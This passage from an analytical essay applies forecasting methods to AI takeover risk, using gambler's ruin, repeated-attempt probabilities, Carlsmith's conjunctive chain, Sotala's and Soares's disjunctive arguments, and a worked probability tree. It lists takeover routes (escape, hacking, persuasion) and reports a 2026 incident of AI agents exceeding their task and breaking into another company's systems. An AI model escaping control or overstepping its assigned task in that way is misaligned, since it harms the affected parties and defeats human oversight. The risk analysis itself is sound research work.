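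An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An expert gives the peaceful ending 80 per cent and "some kind of violence" 25 per cent. The expert then rates four violent endings separately, giving 15 per cent to a clash at sea, 12 to an air strike on Cuba, 10 to an invasion and 5 to nuclear war. Violence now adds up to 42 per cent, which brings the total with the peaceful ending to 122. The expert gave each violent ending a few points because it seemed plausible enough, but didn't subtract those points from the peaceful ending.

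The same expert could therefore make an outcome look nearly inevitable or like a fluke, depending on the question. Listing twelve ways for an AI to seize power will probably lead a person to give takeover a high probability, and listing twelve ways to stop it will probably have the opposite effect.

These studies, together with the historical cases, suggest some rules for anyone who wants to use a counterfactual in a forecast:

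- Fix the outcome and the date first. "Cortés takes Tenochtitlan in 1521" is much easier to prevent than "Spain rules Mexico by 1600".
- Estimate the outcome and its alternatives separately, in equal detail, and then make them add up to 100 per cent.
- List bad luck as well as good luck. Hassig's list of moments when Cortés nearly lost belongs next to Alvarado's massacre, which ruined a conquest that had been going well.
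- Choose a small change that nobody could have predicted, as Hassig advised.
- Ask who would have come next. In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminium, so the world would have had it without either of them.
- Collect the cases before looking at how they ended.

Rescaling is a quick way to apply the second rule. In the missile crisis example, dividing both numbers by 1.22 gives 66 per cent for peace and 34 for violence. Describing the peaceful endings in the same detail is better, because the 80 per cent may also have been too low.

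### A few large contests or many small ones

Even if forecasters knew the odds of every single contest, they would still have to combine them. A classic problem in probability theory, called gambler's ruin, shows how much the number of contests matters. Two sides divide a fixed number of units between them. In each contest, the loser gives the winner one unit, and they continue until one side has everything. If a side starts with i of the N units, wins each contest with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, its chance of ending up with everything is

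(1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

The formula works for any p except one-half. When the contests are even, the chance is simply i/N.

| Chance of winning each contest | Starting units | Chance of winning everything | Average number of contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 of 10 | 73% | 23 |
| 55% | 50 of 100 | Over 99.99% | 500 |
| 60% | 2 of 10 | 57% | 18 |
| 60% | 20 of 100 | 99.97% | 400 |

In the first two rows, each side starts with half the stakes, and one side has the same small advantage in both rows. With ten units, a short run of bad luck can ruin the better side. With a hundred, the luck mostly cancels out and the better side almost always wins. The weaker side should therefore prefer a few big gambles, as Pizarro did when he staked his whole expedition on one ambush. Splitting the stakes also takes time. If each contest took a week, 500 of them would take almost ten years.

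The third row supports Kokotajlo's claim that a party can win without outweighing the rest of the world. A side with a fifth of the resources wins everything more often than not if it wins three out of five contests. But the model assumes the larger side never uses its eight units together. If it did, the small side could lose everything in the first contest. The result therefore depends, as Kokotajlo's argument does, on the small side's opponents failing to form a coalition.

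One side can also be almost certain to win even when a forecaster can't tell which side it is. Suppose a forecaster knows that one side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each contest, but has no idea which. With a hundred units, the better side will almost certainly win overall, but the forecaster should still give each side a 50 per cent chance.

The formula also assumes that contests are independent. Snowballing breaks this assumption because people may join the side they see winning, as in Granovetter's crowds. Suppose two sides have five units each and an even chance in the first contest. If later contests are also even, the winner of the first wins everything 60 per cent of the time. If the first victory raises that side's chance in every later contest to 60 per cent, it wins everything 93 per cent of the time.

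With fifty units each, the difference is even greater. The winner of the first contest takes everything only 51 per cent of the time without snowballing, but is practically certain to do so with it. With snowballing, dividing the stakes more finely no longer cancels out luck, because luck in the first contest affects all the others. The final result then depends heavily on the first contest and hardly at all on any later one. Real momentum can also reverse, as it did in Moscow in August 1991, and the first contest would then matter less.

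### Ten attempts with a 10 per cent chance

Gambler's ruin describes a struggle between two sides. A takeover might instead come from one of many separate attempts, most of which fail. If ten attempts each have a 10 per cent chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

This calculation can make takeover look almost inevitable once there are enough attempts, since fifty would give more than 99 per cent. But attempts on the same society are unlikely to be independent, and both attackers and defenders can learn from failures. In every row of the following table, the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance:

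| Assumption | Chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| The attempts are independent | 65% |
| Defences are equally likely to be strong (2% for every attempt) or weak (18% for every attempt) | 52% |
| Defenders learn, so each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 19% |
| Attackers learn, so each failure adds two percentage points | 88% |

In the second row, all ten attempts face the same defences. If the defences are strong, all ten will probably fail, but if they are weak, one of the first few may succeed. Each failure is therefore evidence that the defences are strong. A forecaster who initially thought strong and weak defences equally likely should, after five failures, think it about 71 per cent likely that they are strong, and should give the sixth attempt about a 7 per cent chance of success instead of 10.

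Learning by defenders makes the biggest difference. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance, even an endless series of attempts has only about a 19 per cent chance of succeeding. Miller's premature conquerors offer hope of such learning, because their early defeat could warn everybody else. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and broke into another company's systems. It is an early test of whether such failures prompt a response.

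Defenders can learn only from failures they hear about. If a company quietly fixes a problem, other companies may leave the same weakness open. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring reports of incidents involving internal systems. Publishing the details is risky, though, because human attackers can read them and later AI systems may be trained on them.

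Assassination attempts show that it can be hard to tell whether attackers or defenders are learning faster. Jones and Olken found that about a quarter of serious attempts killed the leader throughout the 130 years they studied, which suggests that neither side gained much once an attacker had used a weapon. Yet a given leader's chance of being assassinated in any one year fell from nearly 1 per cent in the 1910s to under 0.3 per cent. Guards may have become better at stopping attackers before they could use a weapon, or fewer people may have tried. A forecaster who tracked only the success rate of serious attempts would have missed this fall in risk.

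### Is takeover or safety the long chain?

Forecasters also disagree about which outcome needs more things to happen. In a conjunctive argument, the outcome needs several conditions to hold together, so forecasters multiply the conditions' probabilities. In a disjunctive argument, the outcome can happen in several ways, so each additional way makes it more likely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known conjunctive estimate of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered the period up to 2070 and gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened:

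| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
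| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala took the opposite approach in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), describing several routes to catastrophe. An AI might escape from its developers, or they might release it deliberately. It might gain power through hacking, through persuasion, or because people gradually hand decisions over to it. Sotala also argued that an AI without a decisive strategic advantage, and so unable to rule the world, could still have enough of an advantage to do catastrophic damage to human society.

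Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argued that it is the good outcome that needs several conditions to hold together: researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build the AI have to make good decisions, and the state of the world has to let them use it well. In his view, a failure in any of these could be enough for disaster.

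Neither way of arranging the argument settles the question, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a takeover needs four steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the earlier ones. The chance of takeover is then 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Now suppose safety needs three conditions, each also with a 70 per cent chance given the earlier ones. The chance of safety is then 34 per cent. If every future ends in either takeover or safety, the two results should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 58. Somebody who saw only one of the calculations would put the risk of takeover at 24 or 66 per cent, depending on which one it was.

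Multiplying many steps tends to make an outcome seem too unlikely. Tetlock and Lebow's experiments found the opposite mistake, in which listing many separate routes tends to make an outcome seem too likely. When multiplying steps, people may fail to imagine how different the world would look if all the earlier steps had happened. If AI systems had already done enormous damage by seeking power, for example, this would suggest that people were bad at controlling them. Carlsmith's chain also leaves out other routes, such as a small group that seizes a country with obedient AI.

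Sotala's and Soares's arguments need a different correction, because the routes or failures they list may have a common cause. If five routes to takeover each had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 41 per cent. That chance would be only 10 per cent if all five depended on the same flaw in training, so that either all worked or none did. A reliable solution to alignment would close many of Sotala's routes at once.

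A probability tree combines the two approaches. The forecaster multiplies the probabilities along each branch and adds the results. The branches must not overlap and must cover every possibility.

### A worked forecast

The following example uses such a tree to forecast a takeover within ten years of the full automation of AI research. Every input is illustrative, chosen to show the method rather than to estimate the real risk. The tree asks four questions in order:

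1. Is takeoff fast, with years of progress squeezed into months? The example says 30 per cent.
2. Does one project get so far ahead that its rivals could not stop its systems? This has a 50 per cent chance if takeoff is fast and 10 per cent if it is slow.
3. Does any AI system or small group make a serious attempt to take over?
4. If so, does at least one attempt succeed?

| Takeoff | Lead | Chance of this combination | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success if there is an attempt | Contribution to total risk |
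|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | 15% | 50% | 60% | 4.5% |
| Fast | Small | 15% | 60% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Slow | Large | 7% | 40% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Slow | Small | 63% | 50% | 10% | 3.2% |

The total chance of takeover is about 11 per cent. Somebody makes a serious attempt in about half of all futures, and between a fifth and a quarter of those futures end in takeover. An attempt is more likely when leads are small because more parties are then able to try.

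Keeping the questions separate shows which part of the forecast new evidence should change. Better data on the returns to research effort would mainly affect the answer to the first question, and evidence about copying and chip supplies would mainly affect the second. Tests of whether AI systems pursue hidden goals would affect the third. The conquests, coups and failed expeditions are evidence about the fourth, but only where the attacker and the defences were similar enough to those in an AI takeover.

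It also shows which answers matter most. Learning that takeoff would be fast would raise the forecaster's total to 24 per cent, and learning that it would be slow would lower it to about 6 per cent. By contrast, if a theft of the leader's technology cut the chance of a large lead in a fast takeoff from 50 to 20 per cent, the total would fall by only about one percentage point, because the theft would also put more parties in a position to attempt a takeover.

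The least dramatic combination, a slow takeoff with small leads, deserves more attention than it usually gets because it covers almost two-thirds of all futures. Its chance of success is only 10 per cent, but if that were 2 per cent, the total would be about 9 per cent, and if it were 30, the total would be more than 17. Giving the total as "11 per cent" without a range would hide a good deal of uncertainty.

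Finally, suppose an AI system attempts a takeover and fails, and the forecaster makes a new forecast for the following ten years. Because the attempt shows that such systems exist, the forecaster raises the chance of another attempt to 80 per cent in every row. The new total is about 9 per cent if governments and companies respond well enough to halve each chance of success, and between 17 and 18 per cent if they do nothing.

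On these numbers, the response makes a difference of about nine percentage points. A forecaster who doesn't yet know the response, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely, should say 13 per cent, slightly more than before the attempt. The failed attempt alone therefore changes the forecast much less than learning, perhaps months later, how people responded.
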